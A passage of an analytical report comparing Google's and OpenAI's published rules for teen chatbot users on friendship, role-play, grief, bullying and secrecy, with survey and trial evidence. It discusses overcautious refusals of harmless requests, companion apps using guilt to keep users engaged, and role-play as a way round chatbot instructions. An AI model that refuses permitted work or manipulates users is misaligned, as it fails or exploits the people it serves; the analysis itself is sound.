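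A similar answer would work for the colour. The chatbot could say that it has never seen a colour but that blue is a popular choice, and then ask what hers is. That reply isn't cold, and every rule in the table permits it.

The stronger worry is that invented tastes add up. If a teen asks a chatbot twenty questions like "What's your favourite colour?" and gets twenty invented answers, she is talking to a character, and people get attached to characters. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by an OpenAI staff member, explains that the company doesn't want to give ChatGPT a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion". A favourite colour is only a very small piece of backstory, but a company that wants to avoid the large pieces would find it easier to train a model that doesn't invent the small ones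 either.

### "You're my only friend"

The 14-year-old from the earlier example told ChatGPT that it was the only one who listened. Suppose she now writes that it is her only friend.

Google's rules forbid Gemini from agreeing that it is her friend, since that would be a relational statement and would mean acting like a companion. OpenAI's passages are less clear on this, because she, not the chatbot, introduced the relationship. The ban on encouraging dependence should stop a reply such as "I'm the only friend you need". It might not stop "You can count me as a friend, and let's find you some more", which confirms what she said but also points her towards other people. The wording OpenAI proposed to European lawmakers would forbid that reply too.

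Under all of these rules, a chatbot could respond to the loneliness first, explain that an AI can't be a friend in the way a person can, and then ask about a specific person, such as a cousin or a girl she used to sit with. The 2025 Spec has a similar example, in which a user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand. In the reply OpenAI approves, the chatbot says a short break can be fine, warns that talking to nobody may leave the user lonelier, and asks whether the friends know how the user feels. In the reply OpenAI rejects, the chatbot suggests focusing on what the user already has with it.

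The order of the chatbot's sentences matters a lot. A chatbot that opens with "I'm not your friend" has fully followed Google's rule, but has also rejected a girl who has just said she has nobody else.

OpenAI has made this harder for itself by training the model that adults use to behave in the opposite way. In another example from the 2025 Spec, a user confides that ChatGPT is their favourite AI. In the approved reply, ChatGPT promises to keep the secret, says the kind words mean a lot, and looks forward to "many more conversations together". In the rejected reply, it says that being a favourite doesn't mean much to a language model. Under the August 2026 announcement, the approved reply would break the rules if the user were a teen, because it implies feelings. OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, so the example may no longer stand. But it shows how heavily the rules for teens depend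 on identifying them correctly, because a warm reply that is approved for an 18-year-old can be forbidden for a 17-year-old.

A serious objection to strict limits on friendship is that the commitment to real-world support assumes the teen has some. A girl whose classmates exclude her and whose father frightens her may have no trusted adult at home, and a chatbot that keeps sending her back to her family could leave her feeling more alone. For her, a patient and affectionate listener may be better than none. But affection on demand may also make her less likely to look for a person to confide in, which she needs more than most teens do. Studies of young people are needed to determine which effect is larger.

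However, the rules don't force a choice between the two in a single conversation. They restrict what the chatbot says about itself and its relationship with the user, but not how long or how carefully it may listen. "Trusted resources" can also mean a school counsellor or a helpline, and for this girl the chatbot should suggest those before it suggests her parents.

A crush is an easier case because both companies clearly rule out romance. When testers told ChatGPT for Teens that they might have a crush on it, it said it couldn't return the feelings and offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way". The rules on romance permit the whole reply, but whether the offer counts as relational framing again depends on who is thought to have started it.

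### A character in the school play

Suppose a 15-year-old has an audition and wants the chatbot to read the other part, a nosy neighbour in a comedy. Google's February wording forbids this because it covers role-playing content in general. Google's March wording permits it because the neighbour isn't a harmful character, and OpenAI's rules also permit it.

If a teen reads Juliet in *Romeo and Juliet* and the chatbot reads Romeo, Google's March wording also becomes a problem, because the chatbot would be simulating a romance. OpenAI's announcement rules out romantic language, which makes up nearly all of Romeo's part in the balcony scene. *Macbeth* is a problem too, because OpenAI's ban on first-person violent role-play applies even when the violence isn't graphic.

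None of this serves the purpose of the rules. In a rehearsal, the playwright has already written the lines, and Romeo is speaking to Juliet, not to the teen who plays her. A sensible human tutor would read the part without hesitation.

A broad exception for drama would greatly weaken the rule on romance, because a teen can call anything a play. Someone who wants a boyfriend can write a script that contains one, and role-play is already a familiar way to get around a chatbot's instructions. A narrower exception might work, in which the chatbot reads lines from a published play in order and declines to improvise. Neither company's published rules spell out such an exception, so a teen can't know in advance how the chatbot will respond.

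Even under the strictest reading, the chatbot can explain the scene, test her on her own lines and discuss how an actor might deliver them, without taking a part. That is less useful the night before an audition than having someone to read with, but the loss is modest, and a friend or parent can read with her instead.

### A grieving teen at one in the morning

In the last case, a 16-year-old writes at 1 a.m. that his father died a year ago, that he can't sleep, and that his friends are tired of hearing about it. The 2025 Spec contains nearly the same message, without an age or time. OpenAI's approved reply offers condolences, says that grief often lasts longer than people expect, and suggests a support group or a therapist. It also suggests ways to honour the father, such as making a photo album or planting a tree, and ends by offering to listen. The rejected reply tells the user that friends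 aren't therapists and that he can either dwell on it or move on.

The newer rules would still allow most of the approved reply if the user were a teen, but a strict reader could object even to the condolences. "I'm so sorry" implies a feeling, and OpenAI's announcement says ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings. The Youth AI Safety Institute counts phrases such as "I'm glad you told me" and "I'm concerned" as language that suggests an inner life.

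Taken that far, the rule would stop a chatbot from offering condolences to a bereaved boy. OpenAI can hardly intend this, since its staff member's essay describes the goal as a default personality that is warm without seeking to form emotional bonds. So the company must be drawing a line somewhere between a conventional "I'm sorry" and a claim to share the boy's grief. The announcement doesn't define that line, so the people who write the grading instructions and judge the replies have to decide where it falls.

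Other sentences clearly break the rules. In the Spec's example of a user who feels lonely at night, OpenAI rejects a reply in which the chatbot wishes it could hold the user, says that talking to them makes it happy and calls them special. For a teen, that reply would break the rules on a body, on feelings and on relational framing. Google's rule against simulated intimacy would also forbid it. The approved reply says "I'm here if you'd like to talk" and asks what would help most. "Here" is an idiom that even a helpline's website would use, though a very literal reader might take it to imply presence.

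The commitment to real-world support is harder to follow at one in the morning, when "talk to a trusted adult" may sound like a way of ending the conversation. The chatbot would do better to ask whether his mother would mind if he woke her, or who he could tell tomorrow that tonight was bad, and to mention a helpline that answers at night. It could also invite him to talk about his father. OpenAI's rules don't forbid that, and under the 2025 Spec the model must never quit a conversation about mental health. Google's advice to families is less accommodating, because a child who followed it would not bring a personal problem to Gemini.

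He may then ask to keep talking until morning. When testers asked to talk all night, ChatGPT for Teens agreed, though it added a note about the importance of sleep. For a boy who is grieving and awake anyway, agreeing once may be kinder than refusing. If he returns every night for a month and has stopped talking to his friends, the same reply helps sustain a harmful habit. Neither company has published the point at which its chatbot should change its answer.

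## What the published rules say about bullying and helping to hide harm

Personality limits protect the teen who is using the chatbot. Rules against bullying also have to protect classmates who may never use it, and rules against keeping secrets affect parents who may not know that anything is wrong. Google and OpenAI have published rules on both subjects or close to them, but a promise about "bullying" can cover three different things:

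- A minor asks for insults about a classmate, and the chatbot writes them.
- A minor complains about a classmate, and the chatbot encourages bullying by joining in or suggesting revenge.
- The chatbot belittles the minor who is using it.

A chatbot can do well at one of these and badly at another. To avoid writing insults, it has to recognise a bad request. Not egging on an angry 14-year-old is probably harder, because she hasn't asked for anything the chatbot could refuse, and agreeing with her looks like support.

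### What teens do to each other with AI

Teasing with AI seems fairly common. Qustodio's *Is Google Gemini safe for under 13s?* cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 19% of teens had used generative AI to make content as a joke or to tease someone, and 12% had used it to make new content from a person's voice or image. Qustodio, which sells parental-control software, also cites a study by Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. In that study, one in eight young people knew someone who had used AI to make or share deepfake nudes (fake nude images of real people).

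None of these figures measures bullying directly. The 19% includes harmless jokes, and the 12% could include teens who used their own voice or had a friend's permission. One in eight is the share who know an offender, and the share who are offenders could be much smaller. In a year group of 200, one offender known to 25 other pupils would produce that figure.

The figures also cover generative AI in general, so they don't show how much of this happens in chatbots like Gemini or ChatGPT. They date from around May 2025 or earlier, when Google was about to open Gemini to children under 13.

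The published rules are clearest on sexual fakes of classmates and much less definite on ordinary cruelty. Google's guidelines for Gemini rule out any output that sexualises children. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec prohibits sexual content involving real or fictional minors under any circumstances, so a user cannot lift the rule by claiming that the picture is a joke or that the classmate agreed.

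### What Google's rules cover

Jones Bell and Richardson promise minors safeguards against "encouraging bullying or other types of harassment" in the same list as Gemini's persona protections. This clearly covers a chatbot that encourages a teen to bully someone. Whether it covers writing an insult on request depends on whether helping counts as encouraging. It doesn't cover a chatbot that mocks the teen, because that would be harassing the teen, not encouraging harassment.

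Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which apply to users of all ages, fill part of this gap. Under them, Gemini should not produce bullying, threats, or malicious attacks on individuals or groups. That covers both insults written for a user to send and insults aimed at the user.

However, the guidelines apply to the output, and a chatbot can help a bully without writing anything cruel. For example, a plan for keeping one girl out of every group chat may contain no insults. Google rules out output that would "encourage or enable" dangerous activities, but it doesn't use the word "enable" in its rule on harassment. Its examples of harassment also differ greatly from most school bullying. They cover calls to attack people and statements that dehumanise or discriminate against groups on the basis of legally protected characteristics, but none concerns a pupil's weight, clothes or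 lack of friends.

Google also takes context into account when it judges a reply, including educational and artistic uses.

### OpenAI's exception for insults on request

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, which has since been revised, had two relevant rules for users of all ages. The firmer one bars hateful content about protected groups, including slurs and insults, and users can't override it. In one example, apparently set in a school, a user who likes to taunt another pupil for being gay has run out of ideas. In OpenAI's approved reply, the chatbot declines to write taunts about someone's identity and offers to think of ways to get laughs "without putting anyone down".

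Under the weaker rule, the model should not engage in gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity towards individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so" in a context that breaks no other principle. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user complains that a colleague types slowly. The chatbot should sympathise with the frustration, and OpenAI rejects a sarcastic reply that mocks the colleague. In another, a short, balding professor asks for a roast. The chatbot should deliver one, and refusing counts as a violation.

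| | Google, for minors | Google, for all users | OpenAI, for all users (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a minor bully someone | Unclear | Barred if the text itself is bullying | Barred for protected traits; unclear for other insults on request |
| Encouraging a minor to bully | Barred | Barred if it incites violence; otherwise unclear | Barred unless the user asks for it |
| Belittling the minor | Not covered | Barred | Barred unless the minor asks for it |

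The exception for explicit instructions leaves a gap. If the user in the school example had wanted to taunt a boy for being short, the firmer rule probably wouldn't have applied, and an explicit instruction overrides the weaker one. I doubt that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to write those taunts, and the model may well refuse to write them. But a parent couldn't have been sure of that from these two rules.

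The Under-18 Principles could close the gap, because they rank teen safety above OpenAI's other goals. But that commitment is about how ChatGPT treats its teen users, and it's unclear whether it also protects a boy who is only the subject of the conversation.

OpenAI's announcements about teens don't settle the question. Bullying is not on the list of higher-risk areas that OpenAI published in December 2025 or on the one it gave at the August 2026 launch. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced classifier policies that outside developers can use in their own products. These policies cover six areas, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges, but not bullying.

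These omissions suggest that bullying was not among OpenAI's main concerns when it wrote rules for teens, but they don't show that it has no such protection. OpenAI says that the general principles of the Model Spec still apply to teens and that its developer policies don't reflect all of its internal ones.

### Roasts, comebacks and satire

A 15-year-old wants jokes about his best friend for a birthday party and says the friend has agreed. The chatbot should probably help in part. It could joke about the friend's goalkeeping and taste in films, but leave out his body and his parents' divorce. Refusing would deny the boy something harmless, and suggesting a sincere toast would not give him the jokes he wants.

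Neither company says whether the consent of someone outside the conversation counts, and the chatbot can't check whether it was given. Asking about it could also conflict with OpenAI's 2025 Spec, whose section on illicit behaviour tells the model never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The chatbot can still ask what the friend finds funny, which would improve the jokes and might reveal whether the two are friends.

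If the boy wants the chatbot to roast *him*, the professor example seems to allow it. But the professor is an adult, and jokes about height or hair come close to body image, where OpenAI promised extra care with teens. A few silly insults do no harm, but a boy who asks every night to hear what is wrong with him needs a different answer. Both requests count as explicit instructions under the rule on abuse.

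Comebacks are harder because the user may be the victim. Suppose a classmate has called a girl ugly, and she wants a reply that will "destroy" him. A flat refusal would feel to her like the chatbot taking his side. A cruel reply would give him something to show a teacher and probably prolong the fight. Here too, the chatbot could help in part by drafting a short reply that tells him to stop without attacking him. It could then suggest that she save his message and show it to an adult.

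Google's guidelines have no exception for provocation, so a cruel reply could count as bullying no matter who started it. OpenAI's 2025 exception for explicit instructions might allow the same reply. There is good reason not to rely on who started it, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story and each pupil may believe the other did. Whether a dry, mildly insulting comeback counts as bullying is unclear in both texts.

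When the target is a teacher, the pupil is the one with less power. A chatbot should help a pupil write a sketch about a teacher who sets homework every Friday, because school newspapers have long published such jokes and refusing would protect someone with authority from mild mockery. It should not help with a sketch that mocks the teacher's stammer or invents an affair. If the pupil wants both, the chatbot could exaggerate the homework rule and leave out the rest. Redirecting the pupil to an invented teacher would be safer still, but it would weaken satire about a real school policy.

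Google's allowance for artistic context supports the homework sketch. OpenAI's rule on protected groups, which include people with disabilities, prohibits mocking the stammer. Neither rule settles how much ridicule a teacher has to accept. A teacher has some public authority but isn't a politician, and Google's wording on "individuals or groups" doesn't distinguish between teachers and politicians.

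### Rankings and fake messages

A ranking of classmates by looks can humiliate people without insulting anyone. The user could upload a spreadsheet of names and scores and ask the chatbot only to sort the rows, which is the same task as ranking sprinters for a relay team. The harm comes from what the scores measure and who will see the list.

Partial help doesn't work well here, because if the chatbot listed only the top ten, everyone else would still know they hadn't made it. The chatbot should refuse to rank people by looks and offer something with a similar appeal, such as joke awards with one for every pupil. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether a sorted list "constitutes" bullying under Google's guidelines. OpenAI's 2025 rule on abuse is no clearer, because sorting names isn't obviously abuse and the user has explicitly asked for it.

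A fake message in another pupil's name is more dangerous, and even harder to recognise. For example, a user might ask for a text from Mia to Jake saying that she likes him and wants to meet after school. Nothing in the message is unkind, whether the user is Mia, a nervous teenager who wants help, or a classmate who may be trying to humiliate them both.

Once the user reveals that Mia doesn't know about the message, the chatbot should refuse, because no convincing fake would be harmless. In the nearest published example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and OpenAI wants the chatbot to decline and suggest legitimate ways of dealing with the delay. Here, the chatbot could offer to help the classmate write to Jake under their own name. If the message is for a lesson about online cruelty, the chatbot could write one between invented pupils.

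But until the user reveals it, the chatbot has no reason to be suspicious. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells the model to assume the best when a request is ambiguous. This spares the many users who really are Mia from being questioned, but it also means that a bully who gives nothing away will usually get the message. Rules on what a chatbot may write can't prevent that, so the school has to deal with what pupils do with the text.

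### When a teen asks the chatbot to keep a secret

A chatbot is an accomplice when it helps a minor do something harmful or hide it from the adults responsible for them. It can help a teen keep a secret by promising not to tell, advising her on how to hide something, or encouraging her to hide something she might otherwise have told her parents.

In December 2025, OpenAI listed "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior" among the areas where ChatGPT takes extra care with teens. Extra care is less than a ban, and a parent can't tell from the phrase how the chatbot will reply. Knutsson (2025) reports more specifically, in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, that ChatGPT should avoid advice that helps teens hide risky behaviour from caregivers, even if the teen presents the request as fiction, history or education.

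That last part makes OpenAI's position on concealment stricter than Google's on harassment, where an artistic purpose can count in a request's favour. Google doesn't mention secrets in its promise to minors or its guidelines. Although Google doesn't say so explicitly, it seems fair to read its rules as meaning that hiding an eating disorder could count as enabling a dangerous activity, because the illness can continue longer if nobody notices it.

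The 2025 Spec also has an example about hiding symptoms, written for users of all ages. A user who hates their body asks how to starve without others noticing. The reply that OpenAI approves expresses sympathy, warns that starvation and hiding one's eating are unhealthy, and offers "alternative ways to get to what you want". It doesn't help the user hide the harm, but it isn't good enough for a teen. It doesn't suggest telling anybody, and it offers other ways to reach a goal that may be losing weight they shouldn't lose. According to the Under-18 Principles, ChatGPT should encourage a teen to seek support offline, so a better reply would ask whom they could tell and offer to help them work out what to say.

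ChatGPT also shouldn't promise a teen in danger that nobody will find out, because OpenAI's reviewers can alert a linked parent. The promise would be misleading even if the alerts often fail. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that they failed when testers spent an hour discussing self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

The published phrases concern unsafe or risky *behaviour*, which is a problem when the teen has done nothing unsafe. Suppose the girl whose friends left her out of the group chat finds that they are now posting jokes about her, and she asks how to keep her mother from noticing that she has been crying. The behaviour here is her classmates', so a literal reading would let the chatbot help her hide that she has been crying.

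The chatbot would do better to ask what she is afraid of. Perhaps she expects her mother to take away her phone or march into the school. The chatbot could then help her write a message that begins with what she doesn't want her mother to do. This would respect her reason for keeping quiet and make an adult more likely to find out.

A request to hide messages can be more urgent. If a 15-year-old wants to conceal her conversations with a man she met online, the danger comes mainly from him, but meeting him or confiding in him clearly counts as risky behaviour. The chatbot should refuse to help her hide the conversations and ask whether he told her to keep them secret.

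### A gay teen with hostile parents

A 15-year-old boy writes that he is gay, that his father has said he would throw a gay son out, and that he wants to hide this from his parents. The secrecy rule shouldn't apply, because being gay is not unsafe behaviour. But like the requests the rule should catch, his involves a minor hiding something important from his caregivers, so a model that reacts mainly to the words "hide" and "parents" could apply it anyway.

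A refusal would harm him, because it would treat his sexuality as a danger and leave him to face his father's threat alone. Redirecting him to his parents could be worse. The chatbot should tell him that he doesn't have to come out to anyone before he is ready. It can also help him think about which relative or teacher would be safe to tell, and where he could go if his father carried out the threat. If it suggests a school counsellor, it should advise him to ask first what the counsellor would pass on to his parents.

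Technical help is harder to judge. Locking a phone is ordinary privacy, but instructions for getting around a parent's monitoring app would also help a teen hide contact with a predator. A chatbot could reasonably help this boy lock his phone and decline to explain how to defeat the app, even though he has a good reason to ask, because it can't verify his story. Some people would call that too cautious, since his father may already be reading his messages, but the chatbot can still warn him not to write anything on that phone that he wouldn't want his father to read.

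Now suppose he is also secretly meeting a 24-year-old man. The chatbot shouldn't help him hide the meetings, because they are unsafe, but sending him to his father is still a bad idea. As with the girl whose father frightens her, the chatbot could suggest another adult or a helpline. But neither OpenAI's announcement nor Knutsson's account explains what the chatbot should do when the caregiver is part of the danger.

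Parental alerts add a further risk. If the father received an alert about acute distress, he would know something was wrong even without the conversation attached, and he could then demand to see the phone. A narrow alert would protect the boy better than a transcript, but it would not make him safe.

### Testing the bullying rules

OpenAI now publishes results for teen-specific tests in its system cards, which report how a model performed in safety testing. OpenAI says the tests cover areas including self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. The violence tests might include threats against a classmate, but probably not a cruel nickname. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT. The main findings in its summary cover topics such as crisis support, parental alerts and friend-like behaviour, but not requests to harass someone.

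A fair test would need pairs of similar requests. One pair could be a request to roast a friend who has agreed to it and a request to roast a classmate who hasn't. Another could be a request for help keeping a surprise party secret and a request for help keeping an anorexia diagnosis secret. A good chatbot would treat the two requests in each pair differently. A test that counted only refusals of harmful requests would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused all four.

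Even that would miss a chatbot that encourages bullying, because the teen never asks for anything it could refuse. Testers would have to complain about a classmate for twenty or thirty messages, getting steadily angrier, and see whether the chatbot started to join in.

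## What surveys and experiments with young people show

The personality limits assume that some minors treat a general-purpose chatbot as a friend or confidant, and that the way it talks can make this harmful. Researchers can test the first assumption with surveys, but they need experiments to test the second, and the longer experiments have mostly involved adults.

### How many minors confide in a chatbot

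Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used an AI chatbot. The share rose with age, from 58% of those under 13 to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. When asked which AI tool they used most, 40% named ChatGPT, and only 2% named one owned by a social media company.

Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for company depend heavily on what the survey asks. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed teens about "AI companions". Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports the main result, and Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* gives the exact figure as 72%. The sample was 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17, 341 of them from a panel that was not randomly selected, according to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens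 Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

The 72% figure uses a definition much broader than having an AI friend. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) explain in *I am here for you* that it covers apps such as Character.AI, and also ChatGPT or Claude when a young person uses them to talk about their day, share feelings or role-play a social situation. A girl who once told ChatGPT about a bad day could count, as could a boy who talks to an AI girlfriend every night.

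Results from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, show how broadly the earlier survey defined companion use. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 64% of the 1,458 teens Pew surveyed in autumn 2025 had used any chatbot. Companion use can't be more common than chatbot use, so the two surveys must have counted different things or reached different teens.

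| Survey | Ages | What the question covered | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | 13 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 13 to 17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 13 to 17 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9 to 17 | Ever used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | about 32% |
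| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9 to 17 | Would turn to a chatbot first to discuss feelings | 5% |

(Common Sense Media reports the 32% as 37% of children who use AI.)

Six months of growth probably can't explain the difference between 12% and 32%. A teen who complains to ChatGPT about a teacher has discussed a personal problem but may not consider that emotional support. Common Sense Media also counted very rare use. Only about 11% of all the children discussed their feelings with AI at least once a week, which is close to Pew's figure. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Rithm Project survey that put personal and relational use among teens at 18%.

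The small figures are the relevant ones for personality limits because they cover the children for whom a chatbot might replace a person. Overall, 5% of children would go to a chatbot first, but this rises to 16% among those who rate their happiness at 6 out of 10 or lower and falls to 2% among the happiest. One child wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend", and 11% of AI users sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people do. Among AI users who find it hard to make friends, the figure is 22%.

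The first assumption therefore holds for a minority, and unhappy and lonely children are overrepresented in it. Their parents may not know. In the Pew survey, 28% of parents were unsure whether their teen used chatbots, and 58% were not OK with a teen getting emotional support from one.

### A warm chatbot and a plain one

Kim and colleagues tested how young people react to the kind of language that the personality limits restrict. They recruited 284 pairs online, each an American aged 11 to 15 and a parent. Everyone read two short chatbot conversations, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. Both chatbots encourage the student to raise the problem with the group, and the conversations are almost the same length.

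The two chatbots differ in style. The relational one tells the student that it cares, is always there to listen and has "got your back no matter what happens". The transparent one mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks in general terms about what many students go through. OpenAI's and Google's rules for minors would forbid some of the relational chatbot's lines, but probably not its expressions of sympathy.

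Among adolescents who gave a usable preference, 67% chose the relational chatbot, 14% chose the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. These percentages leave out 27 adolescents who didn't want to chat with either. Among parents, 53% preferred the relational style and 29% the transparent one.

| Adolescents' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
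| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two were equal. The helpfulness gap in the table is larger than the trust gap, and it was only after statistical adjustment that the trust gap was significant and the helpfulness gap was not. If the conclusion is right, a company could drop the relational language and lose nothing useful. The result for emotional closeness is much firmer.

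The finding about vulnerable teens also needs some care, because their average scores for family relationships and anxiety were close to those of a reference population. Kim and colleagues used scales on which the reference average is 50 and one standard deviation is 10 points. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot averaged 46.6 for family relationships and 51.3 for anxiety, while those who preferred the transparent one averaged 51.9 and 44.9. The relational group also reported more stress, and their parents rated their friendships lower than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depressive symptoms didn't differ significantly.

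However, an anxiety score of 51.3 is ordinary. The adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm, and there were only about 35 of them. These results suggest that most young people like the warmer chatbot, and that the few who prefer the plainer one tend to be doing well. This gives only limited support to the claim that vulnerable teens fall for warm chatbots.

The study measured first impressions of a written conversation, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't directly show emotional reliance. The 11- to 15-year-olds in their sample were also unusually familiar with AI; 58% had used a companion app.

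### From a warm style to harm

The causal argument for personality limits has three premises:

- A human-like style makes minors more attached to a chatbot.
- Attachment displaces people in their lives, or delays their getting help.
- Limits on the style reduce that harm.

The claim about attachment has the best support. Besides their own result, Kim and colleagues cite a study in which, after a week of use, people felt a stronger bond with a relational chatbot than with a non-relational one. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of 35 studies, lists human-like personas and supportive companionship among the features that lead children to treat chatbots as human. In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with AI that avoided one.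 Conversations became less enjoyable over time, but attachment persisted.

The claim that chatbots displace time with other people is the weakest part of the case against them. Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told the US Senate that every hour an adolescent spends with a chatbot is an hour of not developing social skills with other humans. The same is true of an hour spent reading a novel. Whether a chatbot displaces social time depends on what the teen would have done instead, and at one in the morning that would rarely be talking to a friend.

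Some young people do describe displacement. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted teen-relevant Reddit posts about companion chatbots into 53 topics, including attachment, dependence and disruption to friendships and schoolwork. But people with a problem are more likely to post about it, so the posts can't show how common it is.

Trial results are less alarming. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* reports that those who spent longer on it each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether ChatGPT used text or voice, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonelier people may simply have talked more.

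The month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI avoids that problem because it varied the style itself. It found no discernible effect on emotional or social health. For social health, the plausible range ran from 0.02 standard deviations worse to 0.10 better, which leaves little room for average harm within a month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and it was less habit-forming than the word games.

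These results make it less likely that a warm style does large, quick harm to the typical user. They are weaker evidence about its effect on a lonely 14-year-old over a school year. An average can hide a small group who do badly, and *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* warns that findings from adults don't automatically apply to adolescents.

It is also unclear whether confiding in a chatbot delays getting help. Of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to get mental health support, which may have helped some of them find it sooner. The other 61% had never received that information, and nobody asked what they would have done without the chatbot.

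The claim that limits would reduce harm has only indirect support. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the transparent style lowered emotional closeness, and they cite similar results for young children who interacted with robots that acknowledged having no human feelings. But feeling less close to a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean depending on it less. The experiment also changed many things at once, including sympathy, first-person language and promises to be there, so it can't show which of these a company would need to remove.

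More specific evidence supports Google's ban on language that expresses needs. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative tactics such as guilt when a user said goodbye. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a general-population sample.

### Lonely teens may come first

Another possible explanation is that lonely teens turn to chatbots, which add little to their loneliness. Most survey findings fit either explanation. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never, but it warns that a single survey can't establish which came first. The comparison is also imprecise because the survey counted summaries in search results as AI, so a child who googles something every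 day may count as a daily user.

Prinstein testified that research with adolescents consistently links companionship use to greater loneliness and worse mental health. The supporting footnote cites an unpublished manuscript on young adults, who count as adolescents only because the testimony extends adolescence to about age 25. Kim and colleagues cite a Danish study in which high-school students who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than non-users. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* classes that study as cross-sectional, meaning it measured students at one point in time.

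Studies that follow the same young people over time can better test whether earlier distress predicts later AI dependence, or the reverse, because they measure both at several points. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* includes a study of adolescents with this design. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that anxiety and depression at 13 predict later use of technology for company and escape, which can in turn increase dependence on AI. This supports the rival reading, that distress leads to dependence. So does their own finding that the links with family relationships, friendships and anxiety remained after they accounted for how much each adolescent already used AI.

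Even if teens are lonely before they start using a chatbot, using it could still harm them. Prinstein describes a cycle in which a teen who lacks social skills retreats to a chatbot, gets less practice with people, meets more rejection and retreats again. This is plausible, but the trials so far haven't shown it.

If the rival interpretation is right, personality limits won't make teens less lonely and shouldn't be judged on that basis. A more useful study would compare equally lonely teens using warm and plainer chatbots. Researchers would have to assign minors at random to chatbot styles and follow them for months, with live conversations and a way to stop if a participant got worse. Kim and colleagues call for work along these lines.

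### What the American Psychological Association advises

The American Psychological Association (APA) thinks the evidence is already good enough to act on. Prinstein, its chief of psychology, told senators that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies", because decades of research on adolescent development show what the urgent risks are. That argument is reasonable for precautions that impose little burden, but weaker for more burdensome ones, since research on friendship can't show how much a chatbot interferes with it.

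In June 2025 the APA published a health advisory on AI and adolescents. It called the effects nuanced and urged developers to protect young people from exploitation, manipulation and the erosion of real-world relationships, according to UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails* (2025). The advisory, as quoted in Gallagher's *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (2025), warns that adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding and are likely to trust characters that present themselves as friends. The companies' limits on relational framing rest on similar reasoning. Kaminske, in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, adds that advice suited to a 12-year-old may not suit a 16-year-old. OpenAI, however, applies one set of principles to everyone from 13 to 17.

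The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) cites rising loneliness and a shortage of mental health providers as reasons people turn to chatbots. The association's June 2026 guide for patients of all ages recommends capping chatbot use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). A parent could apply that test to a teen's chatbot use without deciding whether the chatbot is too friendly.

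*AI Chatbots* (2026), a parents' guide from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP), states that AI companions "are not safe tools for children" and that teens with anxiety or depression may be especially vulnerable.

The APA has also partnered with OpenAI since August 2026. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) announces joint resources for parents and clinicians, including guidance on recognising overreliance, but doesn't mention whether either organisation pays the other. The APA's 2025 advisories came before the partnership, so it doesn't undermine them. But parents who see the APA's name beside ChatGPT for Teens aren't seeing the result of an independent test.

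### The case against strict limits

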